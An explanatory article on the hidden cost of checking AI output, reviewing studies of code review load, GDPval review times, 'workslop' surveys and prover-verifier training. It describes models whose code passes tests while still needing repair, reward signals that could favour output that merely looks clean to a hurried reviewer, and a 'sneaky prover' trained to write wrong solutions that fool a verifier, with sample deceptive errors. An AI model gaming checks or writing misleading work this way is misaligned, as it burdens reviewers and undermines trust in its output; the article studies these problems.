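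Many reviewers seem to expect AI code to take extra work to review. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), developers rated how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation, once it had passed its automated checks. They were less willing when an AI had written it. The difference was largest for refactoring, which means rewriting code without changing what it does: 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI's change than a human's, and 21 were more willing. The reviewer has to confirm that the code still does the same thing, which is hard to see from the new code alone. But the changes in the survey were hypothetical, so some of the difference may be prejudice against AI.

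Project records show only part of the work maintainers do to check AI code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists the reasons maintainers gave for closing pull requests they considered AI "slop". These include code that didn't build, fixes that didn't fix the problem, and changes that the submitter hadn't sufficiently verified. Some maintainers objected to AI code on principle or wrote only that it looked like AI to them, so a closed pull request isn't always a bad one. Most maintainers gave no reason, and in those cases the record shows the rejection but not the fault or the time it took to find it.

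### When the rater is a set of tests

In METR's two code reviews, tests took the place of the human rater. Code that still needed repairs passed the tests, much as an answer with a false claim might get past a hurried rater. Replacing raters with automated tests therefore doesn't necessarily reveal the hidden labor.

For the same reason, these results are not evidence that preference training increases the labor. METR compared finished models that differ in many ways, and none of the studies tested a model before and after training on ratings. Developers also train coding models on test results, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. METR notes that this may make models better at whatever tests can measure than at the rest of the job. In its small study, pull requests that passed the tests had nearly as many problems with documentation and formatting as those that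 failed. Rewarding a model for passing tests would then do little to reduce those problems and could add to them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing two simple tests, its code became harder to read.

Ratings might help here, because a programmer who compares two working solutions can see that one is shorter or better documented, and a reward model could learn to prefer it. METR raises the similar possibility that AI judges could reward qualities that tests don't cover. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's better code quality suggests that something in its development reduced the integration work it left to maintainers, but METR's comparison can't show whether the cause was training on ratings, training on tests or something else.

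## A company that doubled its code output and the reviewers who had to check it

In METR's trial, the developers who used AI did most of the checking themselves. In a company, a colleague usually reviews each change before it goes into the product, so some of the checking falls to someone who had no say in how the author wrote the code.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company and 196,212 of their pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools and had many new code repositories, so the researchers treat their results as closer to an upper bound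 than to an industry average.

The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025.

### Comparing developers with their own past

He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after that developer first used an AI tool. Comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because early adopters were already far more productive before they adopted AI. Output across the company was also changing for other reasons, so they subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, where "staggered" means that people start at different times.

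Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after starting to use AI, a rise of 30%. Over the same months, colleagues who don't use AI go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%. Dividing 1.30 by 1.10 gives a rise of about 18%, which is the estimated effect of AI under this design.

The estimate is only right if the developer's output would have grown as fast as the colleagues' did without AI. The two groups' output followed similar trends before adoption, which supports this assumption. But a developer who started using AI and working longer hours in the same month would still distort the estimate.

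He and colleagues estimate that developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use, reaching about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 among both users and non-users, and the data can't show how much of it AI caused. Under two stricter methods, the estimated average effect of adoption was only 14–18%, and neither estimate was clearly distinguishable from zero.

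Developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

### Twice the load for each reviewer

The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The company closed the gap mainly with automated review. The share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all pull requests, so their number grew with the total. The median reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment as before, but still commented on only about three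 a month.

Percentages hide part of this change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests before the increase there were later about 310, which works out roughly as follows:

| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 150 |
| None | 11 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | about 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, so total human checking probably rose. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

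Reviewers approved twice as many changes a month without comment but commented on no more than before, which suggests that the extra changes got less attention. An approval without a comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to add, and the records don't show how long anyone spent reading.

The company labeled the pull requests it attributed to AI. He and colleagues compared these with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labeled ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. They also received about 9% more human comments, though they didn't go through more rounds of revision.

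They didn't necessarily take 20% more work to review, because the time includes waiting, and a reviewer with twice as many requests may leave one until the next day. Developers may also have used AI for changes that were harder to review for reasons other than size.

Careful review got slower. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Average waits across the company fell mainly because more changes skipped careful review.

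### Neglected checks or unnecessary ones

If reviewers had let through many more bad changes, developers would probably have had to undo or repair more of them. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier pull request, fell slightly. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-labeled change than after merging another change. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than especially busy with repairs.

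Much of the human review may therefore have been unnecessary. Before the increase, half of all pull requests already got an approval without comment, so the company may have lost little by dropping some of these reviews. AI reviewers may also have caught some of the errors that people used to catch. Evidence from open-source projects also supports the possibility that much of the review was unnecessary. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by AI agents with the same number by people. The agents' changes introduced bugs at a similar or lower rate, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

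The other possibility is that reviewers neglected checks that mattered and the harm hasn't shown up yet. The measure of follow-up fixes counts only those by the same author, in the same repository, within 14 days. It excludes a fault that a colleague repairs, or one that a customer finds two months later. He and colleagues had no records of incidents or bug reports. They estimate that each developer's bug-fix pull requests rose to 2.6 times the earlier level by April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but they couldn't tell whether these fixed old bugs or new ones in AI-written code. Part of the rise may also come from AI tools writing titles that make fixes easier to recognize.

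Some harm from shallow review would be slow to appear. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of code review from programmers' blog posts and Reddit threads. In this theory, reviewers with too much to read skim it, and clean-looking AI code makes them less watchful. They then learn less about their own code base, which makes them worse at reviewing the next change. The researchers organized these programmers' opinions but did not test them. If they are right, the harm appears when somebody has to change code that nobody on the team understands.

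In the cost formula, the company reduced the human checking time $t$ per change. Reviewers may also have accepted a larger share of the faulty changes, which would raise $m$. Reverts and quick fixes are weak evidence about this, because they include only errors that someone has already found. The results make a sudden wave of serious errors unlikely, but that is consistent with both readings. The two readings may each be right about different changes, since skipping human review is much safer for a spelling correction than for login code. The company could find out by having experienced engineers thoroughly review a random sample of the changes that would otherwise skip human review, and counting the faults they find.

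### How reviewers say they check AI code

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries. They asked each person matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI:

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
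| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Runs or inspects tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrites part of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Blocks the change while part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Respondents were more likely to run or inspect the tests for AI code, but less likely to accept them as sufficient. Some explained that AI-written tests can be superficial, so the tests need checking too. A reviewer who reasons through every critical case or rewrites part of the code redoes some of the author's work. In Zhou's experiment with AI judges, working out the answer first made checking much more reliable, but few ways of checking take more work.

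Reviewers also said they ask for clarification less often when AI wrote the code (50.0%, compared with 70.9% for human-written code). They can ask a human author why a line is there, but the person who prompted the AI may not know.

The survey doesn't show that checking AI code takes longer overall. Respondents chose about three ways of checking difficult logic for both AI and human code, and they ranked their activities by time spent without estimating minutes. For AI changes, they ranked running the code higher and writing feedback lower.

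*Who Pays the Review Cost?* is by the same researchers and appears to use the same 239 respondents, so it isn't independent evidence. In it, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. The researchers use the term "reviewability debt" for the explanation, testing and responsibility that a submitter leaves out and a reviewer has to supply.

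Many respondents try to shift this work back to the submitter. Before they start reviewing an AI-written change, 66.5% want it to pass its automated tests, 56.9% want a clear description, and 41.8% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. If the description is vague and looks AI-generated, 64.9% are more likely to postpone or skip the review. A volunteer who maintains an open-source project can refuse a change on these grounds, but this may be harder for an employee whose company has set a target for merged pull requests.

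People may also be less careful than they say they are in a survey. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-labeled changes were about as likely as others to get a human review, and most human reviews contained no comment. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code change. Labeling the change as AI-written made no detectable difference to their decisions, but they accepted more wrong changes when the code was more complex.

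### Review rates in open-source projects

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) measured human review in open-source AI projects at 224 organizations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they could detect no AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters up to June 2026. In the later period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code.

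Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detected AI use, the same share as in 2024. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. The clearest difference was among 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of changes. Their review rate was about 50% in 2024 and later fell below 30%, or to about 40% when the researchers followed a fixed set of repositories.

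Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026, the rate in reviewed pull requests was 36% of its 2024 level where the researchers detected AI use and 46% where they didn't. Bodkin and colleagues read this as a sign of reduced attention and use it to argue for audits in which developers at AI companies have to explain their own code to an independent examiner.

However, comments per line can fall without any reviewer doing less. If contributors submit 183% more code and reviewers write as many comments as before, the rate falls to about 35% of its earlier level ($1/2.83$). So the figures are better evidence that review hasn't kept pace with the volume of code than that reviewers are working less. The similar fall for the other group may reflect AI use that the researchers couldn't detect.

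Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite trend in a different sample of public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the AI agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen close to the rate for human-written changes, about 14%. However, for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the one who had told the agent to write it. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agents' code therefore gets more or less independent review than human code depending on whether that person counts as a reviewer or as the author.

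Human review of AI code became less common at one company and more common in one set of open-source projects. This may be because the company had an output target and AI reviewers to take over the work, but neither study tested this explanation.

### Why agents' pull requests can merge faster

On average, AI pull requests don't take longer to merge than human ones, although we would expect them to if AI code took more checking. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample, agents' pull requests merged several times faster than human ones. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also found faster average merges for all five agents they studied, but the difference was negligible for three of them and small for GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex.

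Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest a possible explanation, that people give agents easier work. The most common tasks in the agents' pull requests were documentation, tests, and updates to the outside software a project uses. These are often simple to check, and a mistake in the documentation rarely breaks a program. The researchers did not compare merge times within each type of task.

An example with invented numbers shows how it could work. Suppose AI-written changes take 20% longer to merge than human ones for every type of task, but people use agents mostly for documentation:

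| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to merge a documentation change | 2 | 2.4 |
| Hours to merge a new feature | 20 | 24 |
| Share that are documentation | 30% | 80% |
| Average hours to merge | 14.6 | 6.7 |

The AI-written changes merge in less than half the time on average, even though each type of change takes longer. This is one way to reconcile the open-source results with the 20% delay at the company. For the company, the researchers compared changes by the same author and adjusted for size but not for type of task, so differences in the work could also explain part of the delay.

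Merge times also exclude rejected pull requests, even though someone may have spent an hour finding out why a change was unacceptable. In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data, projects rejected 2,135 of 9,428 agent pull requests, including 843 of the 1,355 by an agent called Devin. Pull requests that merged quickly may also have involved considerable discussion. Merged pull requests by Copilot, Cursor and Devin drew more comments than those by humans.

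### What the author's rating leaves out

An author can be right to like an AI tool that makes a colleague's work harder. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer can write a change by hand or use one of two AI tools:

| Minutes per change | Author | Reviewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Tool A | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Tool B | 60 | 20 | 80 |

Tool A saves the author 70 minutes and adds 25 minutes to the reviewer's work. The company still saves 45 minutes, so the extra review alone is no reason to give up AI. But an author who rates the two tools on time saved will prefer A, even though B saves the team 15 minutes more per change. If a developer of AI models trained on such ratings, the reward would favor code like A's, and the reviewer's 25 minutes would be hidden verification labor.

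Asking the author again later wouldn't necessarily correct this. Hindsight ratings worked for the shoppers because they found out they had bought the wrong product, but an author may never find out how long a colleague spent reading the code. Where developers review each other's work, they also spend extra time reviewing, but on other people's pull requests, so they have little reason to blame the tool they used for their own.

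Tool B can also add to the reviewer's work. If the author uses the saved hour to submit a second change, the reviewer spends 40 minutes instead of 20, even though each change is as easy to check as before. Much of the doubled load at the company could have come from this. Volume rose because developers used AI more, and the study didn't test whether preference training had made each change harder to review.

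The company's measure had the same gap as the author's rating, because a count of merged pull requests gives a silent approval the same weight as a careful review. A model trained to get its code merged would gain from anything that speeds up approval, including both code that is clear and easy to check and code that merely looks clean to a busy reviewer.

Reviewers' ratings would capture some of what authors miss, since reviewers know when a change was tedious to read. But a reviewer who approved a faulty change after a quick look would probably rate it as easy to review.

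## Office work: expert review time and workers' reports of rework

Most office work has no automated tests and no public record of who reviewed it. Researchers have estimated how long people spend checking AI output by timing experts while they judge it and by asking workers how they spend their week.

### Counting review and redone work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested their company's AI models and others on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built each task from work they had done in their jobs, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. The main results cover 220 tasks, which take a professional 404 minutes on average.

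Other experts from the same occupation then ranked the model's work against the professional's without being told which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equaled or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. It did especially well on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. Layout is part of professional work, so this doesn't show that the experts overlooked errors. They also had far more time than most raters. They spent an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task, and someone who rates chatbot answers in three minutes could not check work like this.

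Patwardhan and colleagues used the 109 minutes to estimate how long a task takes if the professional tries a model first, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

Here $M$ is the time the model takes, $R$ is the review time and $H$ is the time to do the task by hand. The win rate $w$ is how often experts rated the model's work better than the professional's. This is the earlier cost formula, with $R$ as the checking time $t$, $1-w$ as the chance $p$ of a bad output and $H$ as the time $h$ to redo it. It assumes the checker never misses an error, so the false positive rate $m$ is zero and the missed-error term $pmL$ drops out.

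GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% and took about 4.5 minutes per task. The expected time is therefore $4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404$, or about 360 minutes. The professional saves 44 minutes and works 1.12 times as fast. Comparing only the 404 minutes with the model's 4.5 gives a "naive" speed-up of 90 times.

A professional could also keep asking the model for new attempts until one is good enough. At a win rate of 39%, this takes $1/0.39$, or about 2.6, attempts on average. Including a review of each attempt, the total is 291 minutes, a speed-up of 1.39 times.

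| Model | Win rate | Naive speed-up | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

A figure below 1 means that using the model takes longer than working by hand. GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models but the only one that would have slowed professionals down. A model saves time on the first attempt only if $wH$ is greater than $M + R$, which here requires a win rate above roughly 28%.

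These win rates date from 2025, and current models are much stronger. The formula implies that if a model as fast as GPT-5 won 80% of the time and review still took 109 minutes, the professional would work about 2.1 times as fast. Even at a 100% win rate, the speed-up would be only about 3.6 times, and nearly all the remaining time would be review. Professionals would probably review such a reliable model less carefully, which would lower $R$ but could let more errors through.

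### What the calculation leaves out

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes. They had more experts grade the GPT-5 work that had been rated worse than a professional's. About 3% of it was catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. That is at most 1.8% of all GPT-5's work. If reviewers missed half of these cases, each one would have to do harm equal to about 87 hours of work to cancel the average saving of 44 minutes per task. A wrong diagnosis could easily do more harm than that, but a bad slide deck probably wouldn't.

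Other simplifications make the model look worse than it is. Work that loses to an experienced professional's may still be usable. The experts rated only about 29% of GPT-5's losing work as bad or catastrophic, and in 23% of cases they thought the model's version was better. If the professional redid only the bad and catastrophic work, the expected time would fall to about 185 minutes, a speed-up of 2.2 times. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to review a human professional's work. The 109 minutes include reading the request and the reference files, which the person responsible for the task would already know.

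The calculation can't show whether one model's work is harder to check than another's, because it uses the same review times for every model. A win rate doesn't measure this either. Two reports could both be rated better than the professional's even if one took half an hour to check and the other took three hours.

The time spent writing the request is also missing. GDPval's requests describe exactly what the professional wants and where to find it. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to infer the missing context. A user who wants the better result therefore has to spend time writing the longer request.

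But a model can take over some of the checking. The researchers told GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and look for faults before submitting them. Black squares had previously appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and the new instructions eliminated them. The instructions and some other changes to the setup together raised GPT-5's win rate by about five percentage points.

### Work that looks finished to the sender

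In GDPval's calculation, a professional reviews the model's work before anyone else uses it, but in a real office, people may pass AI output on without checking it.

BetterUp Labs, part of a company that sells leadership coaching, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed US desk workers in 2025 about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork*, 40% of the 1,150 respondents had received workslop in the previous month, and each case took about two hours to resolve. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"* adds that 53% admitted that some of the work they sent might be workslop.

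The company puts the cost of workslop at \$186 per employee per month, and at more than \$9 million a year for an organization of 10,000 people. These figures roughly agree only if the \$186 applies to the 40% of employees who received workslop, since $4{,}000 \times 186 \times 12$ is about \$8.9 million.

Not all of the two hours is additional work. In the second article, BetterUp gives the time as 1 hour and 51 minutes, "about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves." This could mean either that recipients would have spent 91 minutes on a colleague's work anyway, or that the sender would have needed 91 minutes to do properly what took the recipient 111. A BetterUp researcher told AB magazine, an accountancy publication, that the time is 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI, but that doesn't settle which meaning is right.

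On the first reading, workslop adds 20 minutes to the recipient's work. If the \$186 covers all 111 minutes, the additional cost is only about \$34. On the second reading, the sender has passed an hour and a half of work to a colleague, who takes 20 minutes longer to do it. The company then loses those 20 minutes plus the time the sender spent producing the draft.

The second reading would be a clear case of hidden verification labor if developers trained on the sender's rating. The sender has saved up to 91 minutes and might give the tool a thumbs-up, while the recipient, who did the work, can't rate it. As with the programmer and the reviewer, the person who chooses the tool isn't the one who checks its output. *AI Debt*, a preprint on this kind of shifted work, argues for this reason that employers should measure whole workflows and not just the time individual users save.

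The survey counts only work that recipients believed was workslop. They may have blamed AI for a bad memo that a colleague wrote without it, and they couldn't report errors they never noticed.

BetterUp and Stanford later extended the survey to nearly 2,300 workers in the US, Canada and the UK, up to March 2026. BetterUp reports that 44% of Canadian desk workers had received workslop in the past month and 55% admitted sending it. Across the survey, fixing unhelpful AI output still took roughly two hours. These figures don't show a trend, because the original survey covered only the US. BetterUp also has a commercial reason to publicize the problem, since it advertises its coaching platform alongside the findings.

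### Eleven hours saved and 6.4 hours spent

Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *The Work AI Index 2026*, asked workers how much time they spend making AI usable. The survey comes from the Work AI Institute, which belongs to Glean, a company that sells a workplace AI platform. Seven of the report's authors are academics at different universities. In December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the US, the UK and Australia who did most of their work on a computer.

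Workers said that AI automation saved them about 11 hours a week. They also reported spending 6.4 hours a week on what the report calls "botsitting":

| Activity | Hours per week |
|---|---|
| Giving AI context | 2.3 |
| Supervising its output | 2.2 |
| Debugging | 1.7 |
| Other, such as cleaning up and switching tools | 0.2 |

Supervising and debugging, which together take 3.9 hours, are roughly what this reference calls checking and error-finding. Giving context is more like briefing a colleague, and most of it happens before there is any output to check. GDPval leaves this time out because its tasks start from a complete request. Even debugging includes some prompting, because workers often try to fix a bad answer by asking again.

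Subtracting the 6.4 hours of botsitting from the 11 hours saved gives the true net gain, 4.6 hours, only if workers left botsitting out when they estimated their savings. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* assumes they did when it writes that more than half of the saved time "comes back in another form." But someone who says that AI cut a four-hour report to one hour may already have included the checking in that hour.

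The survey's other figures suggest that workers had already subtracted at least some of their time with AI from the 11 hours they reported saving. Botsitting made up 37% of their time with AI, which implies a total of about 17 hours a week. The rest went to producing work with AI, learning the tools and building agents. If workers had subtracted none of those 17 hours, they would be losing about six hours a week overall, yet 75% of them said AI made them more productive.

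Workers who reported gains in both productivity and quality spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for those who reported the least benefit. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to treat all 6.4 hours as waste. Glean also writes that "not all botsitting is bad."

On average, 39% of workers said they sometimes deliver AI-assisted work that they haven't fully checked, and 12% said they knowingly deliver output they believe is wrong. The report's finding that 69% of AI users admit to "botshitting" is less informative because it also includes people who used tools their employer hadn't approved.

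Glean sells a platform that connects AI to a workplace's information, so it has an interest in how people interpret these results. In the headline of its press release, *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), it blames the lost gains on "lack of context", a problem its product is meant to address. The sample also leans towards senior staff, technology companies and heavy AI users, although Hinds and colleagues report that the main findings hold after adjusting for several of these differences.

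A more basic weakness is that workers estimated all the hours from memory. Developers in METR's study believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, even though they were estimating its effect on specific tasks they had just spent months recording. Office workers asked about a typical week have less information to work from. They may forget a routine check that found nothing and remember an infuriating hour spent on one mistake, so their estimates could be too low or too high.

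### Whether workers still gain

Other software companies have published similar surveys. Zapier, which sells automation software, surveyed more than 1,100 US workers who use AI. According to Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026), 58% said they spend at least three hours a week revising or redoing AI output, but 92% said AI makes them more productive. Workday's *The Productivity Paradox* estimates that organizations lose nearly four of every ten hours they gain from AI to correcting and rewriting poor output.

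These companies count different activities, so their figures can't be averaged. But by their own estimates, workers save more time than they spend on repairs, so AI can bring a net benefit even when checking and fixing its output takes a lot of time. In Workday's figures, about six of every ten hours saved remain after repairs. In Glean's, workers gain at least 4.6 hours a week, if the savings figure already subtracts the other time spent using AI.

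A net time saving doesn't necessarily increase output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports substantial time savings in a survey of workers, but almost no correlation (0.008) between the time saved on a task and the change in output. Checking could explain part of this if workers didn't subtract the time it took when they estimated their savings. But they may also have used the saved time to do the same work better or to take a longer break. In Glean's survey, too, only 13% said their organization was performing significantly better because of AI.

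### When to stop checking

In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article for The Conversation, Georgia Tech cognitive engineer Karen Feigh explains why checking can be tiring even when it takes little time. Feigh argues that people usually know when something they are making is finished, or at least good enough, but someone checking an AI's work has no such stopping point. They don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like, so they have to decide for themselves what to check and for how long.

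A user who finds an error has to correct it and check again. Checking without finding an error feels like no progress, and people gradually become less vigilant when a system is usually right. Feigh compares this to airport security, where screeners miss rare threats more often than common ones. AI output also gives few clues about where to look, because good and bad work have the same confident tone.

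In principle, another check is worthwhile only if it is expected to save more time than it takes. Suppose each pass through a document takes 10 minutes and catches half of the remaining errors, and each error caught saves 240 minutes, as in the earlier examples.

If the document has a 10% chance of being wrong, the first pass saves an average of $0.10 \times 0.5 \times 240$, or 12 minutes, so it is worth doing. If the user finds nothing, the chance of an error falls to about 5.3%, and a second pass isn't worth doing because it would save only about 6 minutes on average. If the initial chance of an error is 30% and the user keeps finding nothing, the first four passes save an average of about 36, 21, 12 and 6 minutes, so only the first three are worth doing.

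Real users rarely know whether the chance of an error is 10% or 30%, or how many errors a pass catches. A second reading may miss the same errors as the first. Users therefore can't tell whether one pass is enough, and no number of clean passes reduces the chance of an error to zero. An output's length is also a poor guide to how long it takes to check. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on AI in research, points out that evaluation time depends on things like the output's novelty, the available evidence and the user's expertise, and that checking takes time even when the output is sound.

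Feigh uses "verification burden" for the time and mental energy spent on checking, and links to a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems for the term. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) uses the same term for the workload, time and mental effort of managing verification. It predicts that the burden will be lighter in software engineering, where automated tests do the checking. The finding that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI code that passed its tests gives some reason to doubt this.

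Some press coverage made stronger claims than Feigh did. In *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, Wilkins (2026) presented Feigh's article as showing that errors erase any productivity gains from AI. Feigh writes that checking often counters the gains, but also cites research that found real improvements in office work, and says the evidence doesn't establish a universal verification "tax".

Much of Feigh's evidence comes from older research on memory, airport screening and automated systems, so it explains why checking is hard better than it measures how much checking AI users do. Recording users' behavior would be more reliable than asking them to remember it. *Do Employees Double-Check AI?* (Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana, 2026) describes an experiment that uses system logs to track when people verify the AI's claims in a literature review containing fabricated citations and misleading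 conclusions. The experiment varies their time pressure and their ability to check.

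## Training models to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow

An answer takes less work to check if its errors are easy to find. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train a model to write such answers without asking people to rate them. The researchers, then at OpenAI, gave a strong model grade-school math problems and rewarded it for solutions that a much smaller model could check. They then tested whether people could also check these solutions more easily.

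Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by two conditions. Completeness means the strong model's solutions are correct and the checker accepts them. Soundness means the checker rejects every wrong solution, even those from a similar model trained to fool it. No real model meets either condition perfectly, so the researchers aimed for a checker that accepts most correct solutions and rarely accepts misleading ones.

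### The helpful prover, the sneaky prover and the verifier

The strong model was the prover, and the weaker checker was the verifier. Both belonged to the GPT-4 family, but the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. For each problem, a prompt assigned the prover one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it had to write a correct and convincing solution, and in the "sneaky" role a wrong one that looked correct.

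In each round of training, the researchers first train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. This is similar to fitting a reward model to comparisons, except that the winner of each pair is the correct solution, not the one a rater preferred. Then they train the prover with PPO to earn high scores from this verifier. Before the next round, they add the prover's new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the verifier's training data and reset both models to their original versions.

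The prover writes several solutions to each problem in the same role. If $V'$ is the verifier's score for one solution minus the average score of the group, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not fit the role} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \leq 0 \end{cases}$$

A solution fits the helpful role if its answer is right and the sneaky role if its answer is wrong.

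### One word problem in one round

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the research, gives an example. Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The father is therefore 45. Suppose the prover writes three solutions in each role and the verifier gives them these invented scores:

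| Role | Solution | Score | $V'$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Clear, answer 45 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Helpful | Muddled, answer 45 | 0.2 | –1.0 | –1 |
| Helpful | Plausible, answer 36 | 1.4 | 0.2 | –0.2 |
| Sneaky | Plausible, answer 36 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sneaky | Clear, answer 45 | 1.6 | 0.8 | –0.8 |
| Sneaky | Incoherent, answer 12 | –0.2 | –1.0 | –1 |

The muddled solution gets the lowest reward in the helpful group even though its answer is right, so training pushes the prover to write clearly. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness before the verifier's score, but it worked less well. They suspect the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell their solutions apart without checking the math.

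In OpenAI's example, the sneaky solution from round 1 correctly gives Shawna's age as 9 but then gives 5 × 9 as 36. The next verifier trains on wrong solutions like this one, so the prover has to make less obvious errors. By round 3, the sneaky solution gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, but the first uses 5 instead of Aliya's age, which a checker can notice only by comparing the solution with the problem.

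### Forty-five seconds per solution

To test whether people benefited, the researchers gave 75 raters 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each rater saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each version of the model. The experiment produced 15,983 judgments.

For comparison, the researchers also trained the prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible. Raters took longer to judge them correctly and, according to OpenAI, made nearly twice as many errors as on solutions from before this training.

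Raters became faster and more accurate over the rounds of checkability training. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved considerably more problems. But its task accuracy rose only about half as much as that of the model trained for correctness alone, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained for correctness alone.

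The checkable model's lower accuracy could cancel much of the benefit for users. Half the solutions in the test were wrong, whichever model wrote them, but in ordinary use the more accurate model would produce fewer wrong solutions. Suppose people miss a share $m$ of the wrong solutions from the checkable model and twice that share from the other. The checkable model is wrong 40% of the time, so people would miss errors in $0.4m$ of all its solutions. The other model is wrong 20% of the time, so they would miss errors in $0.2 \times 2m$ of its solutions, which is also $0.4m$. Users of the checkable model would spend less time checking, but they would have more work to redo and no fewer missed errors.

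This calculation is rough because OpenAI's error figure combines wrong solutions raters accepted with right ones they rejected. It may also undervalue checkability training, since raters had the most trouble checking the correctness-trained model's solutions to problems it couldn't reliably solve, where users most need to catch errors.

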